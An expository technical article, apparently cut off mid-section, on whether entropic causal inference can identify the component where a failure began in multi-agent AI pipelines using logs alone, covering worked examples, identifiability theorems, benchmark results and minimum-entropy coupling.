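# Entropic causal inference for finding which component started a failure in a multi-agent AI system, using logs alone

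## Agent pipelines, their logs and the question of where a failure began

Entropic causal inference is a statistical method for deciding which of two variables causes the other, using only a record of their values. Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues introduced it in *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) as a version of Occam's razor. They assume the true direction is the one that needs less outside randomness to explain the data. It is an open question whether the method could help find the origin of failures in systems of AI agents.

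Here, an agent is a large language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and often some tools, such as a search engine. An agent pipeline joins several agents and tools, which pass messages, files or results to one another to complete a task. When the result is wrong, the developer wants to know in which component (an agent, a tool, a memory store or the program that coordinates them) the failure began. Often the only evidence is the log, the stored record of what each component received and produced. The log is hard to interpret because the symptom tends to appear away from its cause. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, points out that an error often stays invisible when it arises and surfaces only after it has spread through later exchanges.

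### A pipeline that returns a wrong answer

A pipeline that answers questions about companies might have four components. A planner turns the user's question into instructions, a retriever searches a store of documents, a writer drafts an answer from what the retriever found, and a checker approves the draft or sends it back.

A user asks for a firm's revenue in 2023. The planner sends the retriever a query for the revenue figure in the firm's latest annual report, which covers 2024. The retriever fetches the 2024 figure, the writer presents it as the figure for 2023, and the checker approves the draft because its number matches the one in the retrieved passage. The user receives a wrong answer, although nothing crashed and no component reported an error.

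How much of this a log preserves depends on the developer's settings. OpenTelemetry is an open, vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because such text is often large and may be sensitive. A developer has to opt in to keep it. For the run above the difference looks roughly like this:

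| Component | What it did | In a default log | Only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Asked for the latest report instead of the 2023 one | Model name, token counts, no error | Its instructions, the user's question, its message |
| Retriever | Fetched the 2024 figure | Tool name, no error | The search query and the passage |
| Writer | Gave the 2024 figure as that of 2023 | Model name, token counts, no error | The text it was working from, the draft |
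| Checker | Approved the draft | Model name, token counts, no error | Its instructions, its verdict |

From the default log nobody could tell that the run had gone wrong at all, let alone where.

Some logs fall in between and keep each component's output without its input. In the example, such a log would contain the planner's message and the retriever's passage, but not whether the retriever also saw the user's original question. Fetching the 2024 report was partly the retriever's mistake if it saw that question, but if it had only the planner's message, it did what the planner asked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that output-only logs typically lack the prompt that sets a component's role, the exact history visible to it, and any context that the system inserted. They examined 184 failures logged this way and judged that a developer could not reliably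 identify the origin in at least 21% of them.

Failures with different origins can leave identical logs. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated 216 faulty runs of a workflow that updates a record. In each run, they planted a valid reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. The runs came in pairs that differed only in where the fault entered, and once Zhu and Pu hid the content of the decisions, the two logs in every pair were identical. They also gave five language models logs cut down to the fields that common logging standards provide for. The models still recognised almost every failed run, but they named the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases, against 33.8% to 97.2% with the full logs. The faults were artificial and nearly all of one type, so these percentages may not carry over to deployed systems. But when two origins leave identical logs,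 no analysis of one such log can determine which origin produced it, and knowledge from other runs could at most make one of them more likely.

### What counts as the origin

The planner, the writer and the checker all did something wrong in the revenue example, so "the origin" needs a definition. The usual one comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who also published a benchmark of annotated failure logs called Who&When. They treat a run as a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Write aₜ for the action at step t, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The test for an error by agent i at step t then goes as follows:

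1. Start from a failed run, so that Z(τ) = 1.
2. Replace aₜ by a correct action and leave every earlier step as it was.
3. Let the run continue from the corrected action. This gives a new trajectory, τ′.
4. If Z(τ′) = 0, the error at step t is a *decisive error*.

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the example, the run would have succeeded if the planner had asked for the 2023 report, if the retriever had fetched that report unasked, if the writer had noticed the wrong year, or if the checker had rejected the draft and sent it back. All four errors are therefore decisive, and the planner's is chosen because it came first.

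The third step of the definition is weak because Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions in the imagined run adjust "accordingly to ensure correctness". A real retriever might have mishandled a good instruction too. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same correction could lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

Chen and colleagues define the origin differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation ends in failure. By this definition, an early mistake is not the origin if a later component is responsible for catching it and still could. In the revenue example, the origin moves from the planner to the checker if the checker's instructions told it to verify the year. A default or output-only log omits those instructions. Two careful people using different definitions could correctly name different origins for the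 same run.

A decisive error is a cause in the interventional sense, meaning that changing that step would change the outcome. The log records only the run in which nothing was changed, so it doesn't show what the change would have done. The direct way to find out is to make the change. The system in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs a suspect step again with the same agent and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. This requires a working copy of the pipeline, which an investigator with only the log does not have. The alternative is to imagine the intervention. Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs and mark the decisive errors, which took each of them 23 to 31 hours, and the experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels.

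### Structural causal models, noise and entropy

To draw causal conclusions from logs without replay, one needs a model of how the records came about. The standard tool is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. For the example pipeline, let P, R, W and C be error flags for the planner, retriever, writer and checker. Each flag is 1 in a run where that component made an error and 0 otherwise. (Somebody, or another model, has to set these flags by judging each step.) If errors travel only from one component to the next, the model is

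P = f₁(E₁), R = f₂(P, E₂), W = f₃(R, E₃), C = f₄(W, E₄).

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the terms E₁ to E₄, the *exogenous noise*. E₃, for instance, covers everything apart from a retrieval error that determines whether the writer goes wrong, such as the random choice of words, a confusing table in the passage or an instruction no longer in view. An intervention replaces one of the equations. To force the retriever to be right, we set R = 0 in place of f₂ and leave the other equations unchanged. Correcting a suspected decisive error is an intervention of this kind on a single run.

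The simplest version of the model requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, along with a related assumption called *causal sufficiency*. Kocaoglu and colleagues define this as each noise variable directly affecting at most one observed variable, so nothing unrecorded influences two recorded variables at once. An obscurely worded question that causes errors in both the retriever and the writer would break this rule, because it would be part of both E₂ and E₃.

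The method's name comes from *Shannon entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a random variable. If the variable takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. Suppose the retriever errs in 10% of runs. Then

H(R) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

If it erred in half of all runs, the sum would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. The rarer error is easier to predict, because a guess of "no error" is usually right, and a long record of such flags could in principle be compressed to about 47% of its length. The formula uses only the probabilities, so entropy applies equally well to error types with no natural order, such as "wrong year", "wrong company" and "nothing found".

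### Why one table fits two causal directions

Suppose a developer has the flags for 1,000 runs and wants to know whether the retriever's errors cause the writer's or the other way round. These invented counts will serve:

| | Writer correct | Writer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever correct | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Retriever wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The writer is wrong in 70% of the runs with a retrieval error and in 20% of the others, so the errors are correlated. But we can't tell from the table which error causes the other, because a model with either causal direction reproduces it exactly.

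In the first model, the retriever comes first and errs with probability 0.1. A random number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the retriever. The writer errs if U is below 0.7 after a retrieval error, or below 0.2 otherwise. On average, both err in 70 of 1,000 runs and only the writer errs in 180, as in the table.

In the second model, the writer comes first and errs with probability 0.25. The retriever then errs if an independent random number V is below 0.28 when the writer is wrong, or below 0.04 when the writer is right. Over 1,000 runs, this gives 250 × 0.28 = 70 joint errors and 750 × 0.04 = 30 errors by the retriever alone, so every cell again matches the table.

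*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes this construction, and Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that models in both directions exist for any joint table of two discrete variables. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a million runs would only make the percentages more precise, and models in both directions could still match them.

The two models differ only in their predictions about interventions. If the developer repairs the retriever so that it never errs, the writer's error rate falls from 25% to 20% under the first model and stays at 25% under the second. A team with time for only one repair would want to know which model is correct, but it cannot determine this from the table.

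Logs usually have timestamps, which help. In a single pass from planner to checker, the writer runs after the retriever, so the writer's error cannot have caused the retriever's. But many pipelines loop. If the writer can send the retriever follow-up queries, a bad draft may well cause a bad search, and a single flag per component per run doesn't record which error came first. The order of events also doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, such as the obscurely worded question, which could produce the same table even if neither component influenced the other.

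Any method that works from such a table alone must therefore make an assumption about how data usually arise. Entropic causal inference assumes that the noise has low entropy in the true direction. Ni's review covers several alternatives, including models that add the noise to a function of the cause, which suit measurements better than unordered categories. Ni also warns that some assumptions distinguish the directions when variables have several categories but not when they have only two, as error flags do.

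### General causes and the cause of one incident

Suppose the first model is true, and retrieval errors cause writing errors. The developer then knows that a retrieval error raises the chance of a writing error from 20% to 70%. This helps in deciding what to improve, but it doesn't show what caused the failure in a particular run. Of the 250 runs in which the writer erred, 180 had no retrieval error, so the general finding doesn't explain them. In the other 70, both components erred, but some of the writer's errors might have happened anyway, since the writer also errs in 20% of runs without a retrieval error.

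It is easy to confuse the question of which component's errors generally cause another's with the question of which component started a particular incident. In the revenue example, the planner started the incident, at least by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and that would be true even if the link from retriever to writer were the strongest in the pipeline. Researchers discuss the causes of single events under the name *actual causality*. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) recommends using actual causality for audits after an incident in microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. Failures in these applications often trace back to a handful of interactions.

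Entropic causal inference addresses the first question. It uses a table of frequencies from many runs to infer which of two variables causes the other. Finding where a single failure began requires further steps and additional assumptions.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to use entropic causal inference on the logs of failed agent runs. Searches of research preprints in early December 2026 found none, though they did not cover company sites or news. The survey by Qi and colleagues, from May 2026, compares 29 methods for attributing failures in multi-agent systems and places 12 of them under causal inference. At least one of the 12 is designed to discover causal relations from execution logs, but none compares the entropy of the noise in the two causal directions.

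*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related work, and one of its co-authors is Murat Kocaoglu, an inventor of entropic causal inference. The paper remarks that failure attribution in multi-agent systems can be modelled as root cause analysis, the search for the faulty part of a complex system. Its method trains neural networks as causal models and does not use the entropic criterion. It compares a dataset from normal operation with one recorded after a fault, and looks for the components whose behaviour must have changed to account for the difference. On Sock Shop, a replica of a web application built for testing such methods, it ranked the true cause first in 88% of cases, against 75% for the best rival. The experiments cover simulated data, a physical test rig and microservices, but no agent logs. The method also needs many observations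 from after the fault, but a developer with one wrong answer about one firm's revenue has only a single failed run.

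## Why less noise is taken as a sign of causal direction

Entropic causal inference chooses between two causal directions that fit the data equally well by comparing how much noise each needs. The reason to expect less noise in the true direction is easiest to see in a system with no noise.

### Functions that do not run backwards

Suppose that the retriever in the revenue example can return four kinds of result, and that the writer's result depends on nothing else:

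| Retriever's result (X) | Probability | Writer's result (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage | 0.7 | Right figure |
| Wrong year | 0.1 | Wrong figure |
| Wrong company | 0.1 | Wrong figure |
| Nothing found | 0.1 | No answer |

Here Y = f(X), so a model in which the retriever's result X causes the writer's result Y needs no noise. A model in the other direction has to produce X from Y. Y determines X when Y is a right figure or no answer. But when Y is a wrong figure, X is equally likely to be the wrong year or the wrong company, so the reverse model needs a fair coin toss to select one. Its noise therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0 bits in the true direction.

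The same happens with any function that sends two causes to one effect. Only a one-to-one function works equally well in both directions, and such functions are rare. Compton, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Causal Inference: Identifiability and Finite Sample Results*, note that if X and Y each have n states, with n at least 7, the direction can be recovered for all but a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of functions. With ten states, only 10! of the 10¹⁰ functions from X to Y, about 1 in 2,800, are one-to-one.

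Compton and colleagues add that strict determinism may hold in traditional software but is too strong an assumption in general. It is too strong for a language model that generates words partly at random.

### Allowing a little noise

The general model is Y = f(X, E), where the noise E is independent of X. Suppose the writer times out in 5% of runs and gives no answer, whatever the retriever sent. E then has two values, "normal" with probability 0.95 and "time-out" with probability 0.05, and its entropy is 0.286 bits.

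The time-outs also make the reverse direction harder to model. Before, a missing answer always meant that the retriever had found nothing. Now the retriever had found nothing in only 69% of the runs without an answer. In 24% it had found the right passage, and in 7% it had fetched a passage for the wrong year or company. A reverse model needs noise with an entropy of at least 1.20 bits to reproduce that spread. Both directions now need noise, but the true direction still needs much less.

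Kocaoglu and colleagues make this pattern an assumption. They argue that if X causes Y, little complexity should remain outside the model, so the noise's entropy, H(E), should be small. A model in the wrong direction needs noise to compensate for a function that can't be inverted, so the entropy of that noise should be large.

### Why the noise is not the conditional entropy

Information theory already has a measure of the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, the *conditional entropy* H(Y|X). It is the average of H(Y|X = x) over the values of X, weighted by how often each occurs. One might expect H(E) to equal it, but H(E) is usually larger, for the following reason:

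1. Fix X at some value x. Then Y = f(x, E), which is a function of E alone.
2. E is independent of X, so learning that X = x doesn't change the distribution of E. The distribution of Y given X = x is therefore simply that of f(x, E).
3. A function of E cannot have more entropy than E itself, so H(E) ≥ H(Y|X = x).
4. This holds for every x, so H(E) is at least as large as the largest H(Y|X = x).

In the example with time-outs, the writer's result has 0.286 bits of entropy after every retrieval result except "nothing found", which always leads to no answer. The average H(Y|X) is therefore 0.9 × 0.286 ≈ 0.258 bits, but the noise still needs the full 0.286 bits because it must cover the most uncertain case, even in runs where that case does not arise. In general, the minimum H(E) can exceed even the largest H(Y|X = x), because the same noise variable has to reproduce the distribution of Y for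 every value of X. Finding this minimum is computationally hard.

It would be much simpler to drop the requirement of independence and compare H(Y|X) with H(X|Y). But Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that this comparison contains no new information. The entropy of the pair splits in two ways:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

H(Y|X) is therefore smaller than H(X|Y) exactly when H(X) is larger than H(Y). A rule that chose the direction with the smaller conditional entropy would always name the higher-entropy variable as the cause. But causes need not have higher entropy than their effects. A rare configuration error may have very low entropy and still cause a wide variety of failures.

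### Three rules for choosing a direction

The *noise score* applies the assumption directly by comparing the least possible H(E) with the least possible H(Ẽ), where Ẽ is the noise in the reverse model X = g(Y, Ẽ). The direction with the smaller value is taken as the true one.

Kocaoglu and colleagues originally proposed the *total score*, which compares H(X) + H(E) with H(Y) + H(Ẽ). They included the cause's entropy because X and Y can have very different entropies. Each sum counts all the random bits needed to generate the data, for both the cause and the noise.

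Compton and colleagues (2020) also derive a test that needs less computation. It replaces each noise entropy with the lower bound from step 4 above, so it compares the largest H(Y|X = x) with the largest H(X|Y = y). Again, the smaller value indicates the true direction.

These rules can disagree, and they do so on the table of 1,000 runs from the earlier example, in which the retriever erred in 100 runs, the writer in 250 and both in 70. If the retriever's errors cause the writer's, the least noise that fits the table has three values, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the other direction the probabilities are 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The rules then give these results, in bits:

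| Rule | Retriever causes writer | Writer causes retriever | Direction indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest conditional entropy | 0.881 | 0.855 | Writer to retriever |
| Noise score | 1.157 | 1.021 | Writer to retriever |
| Total score | 1.626 | 1.832 | Retriever to writer |

The rules give different answers because retrieval errors are rarer than writing errors. A model that starts from the retriever needs 0.136 bits more noise than one that starts from the writer, but the retriever's flag has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, against 0.811 for the writer's. Only the total score includes the entropy of the cause. The table cannot show which rule is right.

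The split of H(X, Y) makes the difference between the scores clearer. It follows from it that

H(X) + H(E) = H(X, Y) + [H(E) − H(Y|X)].

H(X, Y) is the same in both directions, so comparing total scores amounts to comparing the terms in brackets, which are the extra bits a model needs because its noise must be independent of its cause. The noise score compares all of H(E). If the true cause leaves its effect very uncertain, that uncertainty therefore counts against the true direction under the noise score, but it does so under the total score only if reproducing it with independent noise takes many extra bits.

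On simulated data, the choice between the two scores seems to matter little. Compton and colleagues (2020) generated random models in which X and Y had 40 states each, so either variable could have an entropy of up to 5.3 bits. Both scores were almost always right as long as the noise stayed below about 4.3 bits. They also tested the rule that the variable with the higher entropy is the cause. This rule worked well while the noise was below about 1.1 bits, but its accuracy fell towards zero with more noise because the effect then usually had the higher entropy. The two scores must therefore depend on more than the entropies of the observed variables. However, the simulated variables had far more states than the two-state flags in the table above, where a difference of a tenth of a bit can decide the outcome.

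### What the theorems prove

The examples so far show only that the true direction can need less noise. To justify the method, we would like to know that the true direction nearly always needs less. Three main theorems address this question, each with its own assumptions about the noise, the cause and the function.

Kocaoglu and colleagues began by counting the values that the noise can take, without regard to their probabilities. For two variables with n states each, noise with n(n − 1) + 1 values is always enough to reproduce the joint table, in either direction. Their theorem assumes that X causes Y and that the distributions of X and E are random draws, with all possible distributions equally likely. It also requires the function f to be *generic*, which means two things:

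- Every value of X can lead to every value of Y, given a suitable value of the noise.
- No two values of X lead to the same value of Y through exactly the same set of noise values.

Under these conditions, with probability 1, any model in the wrong direction needs noise with at least n(n − 1) values. If the true noise has fewer values, the direction is identifiable. For variables with ten states, the threshold is 90 values.

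The proof works by counting the probabilities that can vary freely. Once the value of the cause is fixed, each noise value leads to exactly one effect, so every conditional probability is a sum of the probabilities of some noise values. The reverse model has to reproduce n(n − 1) freely varying conditional probabilities. If its noise had fewer values than that, these probabilities would have to satisfy one of finitely many fixed linear equations. Randomly drawn distributions of X and E satisfy any one of these equations with probability zero.

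This theorem is hard to use in practice because small estimation errors can increase the number of noise values needed in both causal directions. Two conditional probabilities that are both exactly 0.2 may share a noise value, but if a finite log gives estimates of 0.198 and 0.203, the model needs an additional value to cover the difference. The condition on f is also restrictive. It excludes the retriever example, where "nothing found" never leads to a right figure, and Kocaoglu and colleagues conclude from a counterexample that the theorem does not extend to tables with such impossible combinations.

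For real data they therefore used Shannon entropy, which changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. As Ni notes, this meant that the original method's theorem was about a different measure of noise from the one its algorithm used. To fill this gap, Kocaoglu and colleagues offered only a conjecture that the total score is right with high probability for a randomly drawn function if H(E) is at most about log n.

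Compton and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the conjecture for the noise score. They assume that H(E) stays below a fixed bound as the number of states n grows. They also assume that X is reasonably spread out, with a fixed share of its states having probabilities within a constant factor of 1/n, and that f is chosen uniformly at random from all functions of X and E. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, every model in the wrong direction requires noise with an entropy of roughly log log n or more. Since H(E) stays bounded while log log n grows, the wrong direction requires more noise than the true one for large enough n. The number of noise values no longer matters, so E may have a long tail of very rare values.

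The proof treats the choice of f as a game of throwing balls into bins:

1. Every combination of a cause x and a noise value e is a ball, whose weight is the probability of that combination. Every value of Y is a bin. Choosing f at random means throwing each ball into a random bin.
2. Because H(E) is bounded, one noise value must be fairly common. If H(E) is at most c bits, the most likely value has a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ. With 1 bit of noise, for example, it occurs at least half the time.
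3. Consider only the balls with this most likely noise value and with one of the similarly probable causes. There are about as many of these balls as bins, and their weights are similar.
4. On average each bin receives about one of them or fewer, but random throws are uneven. With high probability, the fullest bin holds about ln n / ln ln n balls.
5. That bin is a value of Y with many almost equally likely causes. Its conditional entropy is about the logarithm of the number of balls in it, which is roughly log log n.
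6. The reverse noise must have at least the entropy of this one bin, by the same argument that bounded H(E) from below.

The proof must also ensure that the other balls don't swamp the crowded bin. Compton and colleagues do this by setting aside the bins that receive too much weight from elsewhere, which leaves at least half of the bins.

Steps 5 and 6 use only the largest conditional entropy, so the theorem also justifies the test that needs less computation. But log log n grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 2 for 16 states and 4 for 65,536.

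*Entropic Causal Inference: Graph Identifiability* (Compton, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the conditions. H(E) may now grow with n, provided it grows more slowly than log log n. The cause's distribution may also be much less even. Only a fixed share of its n states need probabilities of at least about 1/(n log n), so the cause's own entropy can stay small. Extending the method from pairs to larger graphs required this weaker condition.

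The improvement comes from a more careful treatment of the balls outside the main group. The 2020 proof treats all their weight as a threat to the entropy of the crowded bin. The 2022 proof treats only large contributions from a single cause as harmful, because a small one adds another unlikely candidate and so only increases the uncertainty about X. The authors suspect that noise of about log log n is close to the most this type of argument can handle.

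Simulations suggest that the method still works far beyond this limit, though the gap between the noise in the two directions shrinks. When Compton and colleagues (2020) set the true noise to about 0.8 log n, the noise in the wrong direction clustered tightly around 0.854 log n. For 64 states, that is 4.8 bits in the true direction and 5.1 in the wrong one. These simulations again used random functions, so they test the limit on the noise but not the assumption about f.

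### Random functions and designed systems

The two theorems about entropy hold "with high probability" over the random choice of f, the function that links X and E to Y. As the number of states increases, the share of all possible functions for which the method fails goes to zero. The theorems do not guarantee that the method works for any particular function, and the probability does not measure how often the method is right about real systems.

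Compton and colleagues (2022) use a uniformly random f as the least restrictive way to put probabilities on functions, so that a phrase such as "almost all" has an exact meaning. They say explicitly that it does not describe how nature produces causal mechanisms. Their result also holds for any other way of choosing f that makes no single function more than nᶜ times as likely as under the uniform choice, where c is a constant.

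That tolerance is too small to cover deliberate design. Engineers build many components to preserve information. A coordinator passes a request to the right agent, a memory store returns what another component saved, and a formatting tool changes the layout but not the content. When nothing goes wrong, such a component maps each input to its own output, so its function is one-to-one. The share of random functions that are one-to-one falls roughly as e⁻ⁿ. For even 1% of components to be one-to-one, some functions would have to be more likely than under the uniform choice by a factor that grows exponentially with n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

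The balls-and-bins proof fails at step 4 if the most likely noise value makes a component copy its input. Every bin then receives exactly one ball from that value's group, so no bin is crowded and the argument for high entropy in the reverse direction fails. The direction may still be recoverable, because the rarer noise values could create an asymmetry of their own, but the theorems do not guarantee it. If a component copies its input perfectly, both directions need zero noise, so the two noise scores are tied.

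The retriever and writer at the start of this section are a more favourable case, because several retrieval errors lead to the same wrong figure. A checker that reduces a long draft to "approve" or "reject" merges even more inputs. For a designed system, asking whether a component merges different inputs is therefore more useful than asking whether its function is typical of all functions.

### The ball and the wall

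A model of even a simple physical system can need less noise in the wrong causal direction. The causality researcher Dominik Janzing described an example in 2019. A ball starts at position X and travels at a fixed, known speed towards a place where a wall appears with some probability. Y is the ball's position after a fixed time. If the wall is there, the ball bounces off it and ends up somewhere else.

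The starting position X is a cause of the final position Y. Predicting Y from X also requires knowing whether the wall is there, so the forward model needs noise, which is 1 bit if the wall appears half the time. The reverse model needs no noise, because the final position shows whether the ball hit the wall, and the two together determine exactly where the ball started. The true direction therefore scores 1 bit and the false one 0, so choosing the direction with less noise gives the wrong answer.

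The total score does better here, but it still can't find the direction. Suppose there are eight equally likely starting positions, and each leads to two final positions that no other start can reach. Then H(X) is 3 bits and the wall adds 1, for a total of 4. The 16 final positions are equally likely, so H(Y) is also 4 bits, and the reverse noise adds nothing. The totals are equal whenever X and E can both be read from Y, because Y then contains all the information in both. If some final positions had more than one possible start, the reverse total could be higher than the true direction's total but not lower, because the true direction's total already equals H(X, Y), the minimum for a model in either direction. Compton and colleagues (2022) observe more generally that the total score seems to cope better with such counterexamples, and they suggest that it may be the better-founded criterion.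 They leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

In an agent pipeline, the same structure arises whenever a component repeats its input and adds something random. For example, a writer agent might quote a retrieved passage word for word and add its own phrasing. A reader could recover the passage from the draft but couldn't predict the exact draft from the passage. If the logged categories kept that much detail, the noise score would suggest that the draft caused the passage. Coarser categories such as "right figure" and "wrong figure" would prevent this error here, but the result would then depend partly on how the investigator defined them.

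Compton and colleagues do not dispute the counterexample. In their 2020 paper, they reply that the low-noise assumption is not universal and that users should judge it for each application. In 2022, they call it a guiding intuition and compare it with Occam's razor, which nobody expects to be right every time. This is a reasonable defence of using the method to generate hypotheses. It also means that low noise entropy cannot establish a causal direction without an independent reason to think the assumption fits the system.

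### Additive noise models and the Tübingen pairs

Whether real causes tend to follow the assumption is an empirical question. The usual test is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of pairs of real variables whose causal direction is known. Researchers give a method the values of both variables and check whether it correctly identifies the cause. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) reports that the collection held 106 pairs in 2022 and that many studies rely on simulated data because it is so small.

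The main competitor is the *additive noise model*, Y = f(X) + E, in which the noise is again independent of the cause but can only be added to a function of it. To test a direction, one fits a curve that predicts the supposed effect from the supposed cause, then checks whether the errors are independent of the supposed cause. They should be in the true direction, but usually are not in the wrong one. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) acknowledges that causal relations in nature do not always have this form. It argues, however, that a different kind of relation would rarely look like an additive noise model in the wrong direction, because the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect would have to match in an unlikely way. The case for entropic inference is similar, since both methods treat an unexpectedly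 simple model in the wrong direction as a rare coincidence.

Additive noise models need numerical values. One can assign numbers to unordered categories, but the result may depend on the numbers chosen. Entropic inference gives the same result however the categories are labeled. This is its clearest advantage for agent logs, where much of the information consists of unordered categories.

On the Tübingen pairs, Kocaoglu and colleagues got 64.21% right with the total score when the method had to decide every pair. They cite 63% ± 10 percentage points for additive noise models, and Compton and colleagues (2020) cite 69% ± 10 percentage points for a second additive-noise method. With about 100 pairs, these differences are not meaningful. The results suggest that the methods are about equally good and only moderately better than random guessing.

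Most of the variables in the collection are continuous, so the entropic method first has to sort their values into bins. Kocaoglu and colleagues used equally wide bins, with the same number for both variables and at least ten observations per bin on average, up to a maximum of 512 bins. In 2020 Compton and colleagues tried the noise score with at most 5, 10 or 20 bins. They also let the method abstain. It decided a pair only if the noise in at least one direction was below a threshold, which they expressed as a multiple of log n, the highest entropy that a variable with n bins can have. The table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the number of pairs decided:

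| Threshold | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 log n | 85.7% (14) | 84.6% (13) | 75.0% (12) |
| 0.8 log n | 64.0% (25) | 73.9% (23) | 61.9% (21) |
| 0.9 log n | 57.1% (42) | 63.0% (46) | 51.9% (52) |
| 1.0 log n | 63.2% (57) | 61.2% (67) | 51.3% (76) |
| 1.2 log n | 60.0% (85) | 56.5% (85) | 49.4% (85) |

The method is most accurate where one direction needs little noise, as the assumption predicts, and Compton and colleagues take this as support for the assumption. With 10 bins, it gets 11 of 13 such pairs right (84.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well only about 1% of the time. But when it has to decide all 85 pairs, it gets 48 right (56.5%), which random guessing would match or beat about one time in seven. With 20 bins, it does no better than random guessing.

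The good results at the strictest threshold are also fragile. Compton and colleagues checked them by shifting the bin boundaries slightly at random, five times for each pair, and taking the majority decision. At 0.7 log n, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 61.5% (of 13 pairs) with 5 bins, and from 84.6% to 66.7% (of 12) with 10. An even stricter threshold of 0.6 log n brought it back to 90.0% and 87.5%, but on only 10 and 8 pairs. They see some stability in these results and call for more research on how to choose the bins. With so few pairs, two or three different decisions can move the accuracy by 20 points.

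The entropic approach has a clearer lead on simulated data. Compton and colleagues (2022) compared it with a version of the additive noise model for discrete data, on graphs of three variables. When the functions were unrestricted, the entropic methods made fewer mistakes at almost every level of noise. When the data came from an additive noise model, the more accurate of the two entropic methods did better with few samples and equally well with many. However, the unrestricted functions were generated at random, as the theory assumes.

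The Tübingen results are only indirect evidence for agent logs. Error types are already categories, so an investigator would not have to divide a continuous scale into bins and would not face the same instability from moving the bin boundaries. But the investigator would still have to decide how finely to divide the errors, and a similar choice in the Tübingen data made the difference between 60.0% and 49.4%.

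## How the least noise is computed from data

The noise score and the total score both need the smallest possible noise entropy in each direction. Trying models one at a time would not find it, because the noise E may have any number of values and f may be any function. Kocaoglu and colleagues made the search manageable by showing that it is equivalent to combining several probability distributions into one joint distribution with the least possible entropy. The exact answer is still hard to compute for large tables, but a simple algorithm gets close, and it is exact for two error flags.

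### Noise as a list of responses

This example uses new error rates for the pipeline that answers questions about companies. The retriever errs in 10% of runs. The writer errs in 80% of the runs with a retrieval error and in 5% of the others.

Suppose that retrieval errors cause writing errors. In any one run the noise has some value e, which settles both what the writer does after a right passage and what it does after a wrong one. Nothing else about e affects the table, so we can describe each noise value by this pair of responses. There are only four pairs:

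| Response | After a right passage | After a wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the passage | Correct | Wrong |
| Always correct | Correct | Correct |
| Always wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reverses the passage | Wrong | Correct |

To match the data, the probabilities of the responses in which the writer errs after a wrong passage must add up to 0.80, and the probabilities of those in which it errs after a right passage must add up to 0.05. A joint distribution that meets such conditions is a *coupling* of the separate distributions, which are its *marginals*. Many couplings fit the same marginals, and the one with the lowest entropy is the *minimum-entropy coupling*.

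Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that its entropy equals the least possible H(E), however many values the variables have:

1. For each value x of the cause, let Uₓ = f(x, E) be the effect that the noise produces when X = x. As before, its distribution is P(Y|X = x).
2. All the Uₓ are functions of the same E, so together they form a coupling of the distributions P(Y|X = x). H(E) is therefore at least as large as the entropy of this coupling, and so at least as large as the minimum.
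3. Now start from the minimum-entropy coupling. Draw a complete list of responses from it, independently of X, and call the list E. Let f(x, E) pick out the entry for x. This model reproduces the table, and its noise has exactly the entropy of the coupling.

The calculation for the reverse direction couples the distributions P(X|Y = y) instead. Each direction has one distribution to couple for each value of the supposed cause. Two binary error flags therefore give two distributions with two states each, and two variables with ten error types each give ten distributions with ten states each.

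### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Finding the coupling with the lowest entropy is much harder than finding the one with the highest, which makes the responses independent. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of two couplings has at least the average of their entropies. The minimum therefore lies at a corner of the set of couplings, meaning a coupling that is not a mixture of two others. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states, and an algorithm can't use concavity to determine which ones it can safely skip.

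Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2012), in *On the Hardness of Entropy Minimization and Related Problems*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target.

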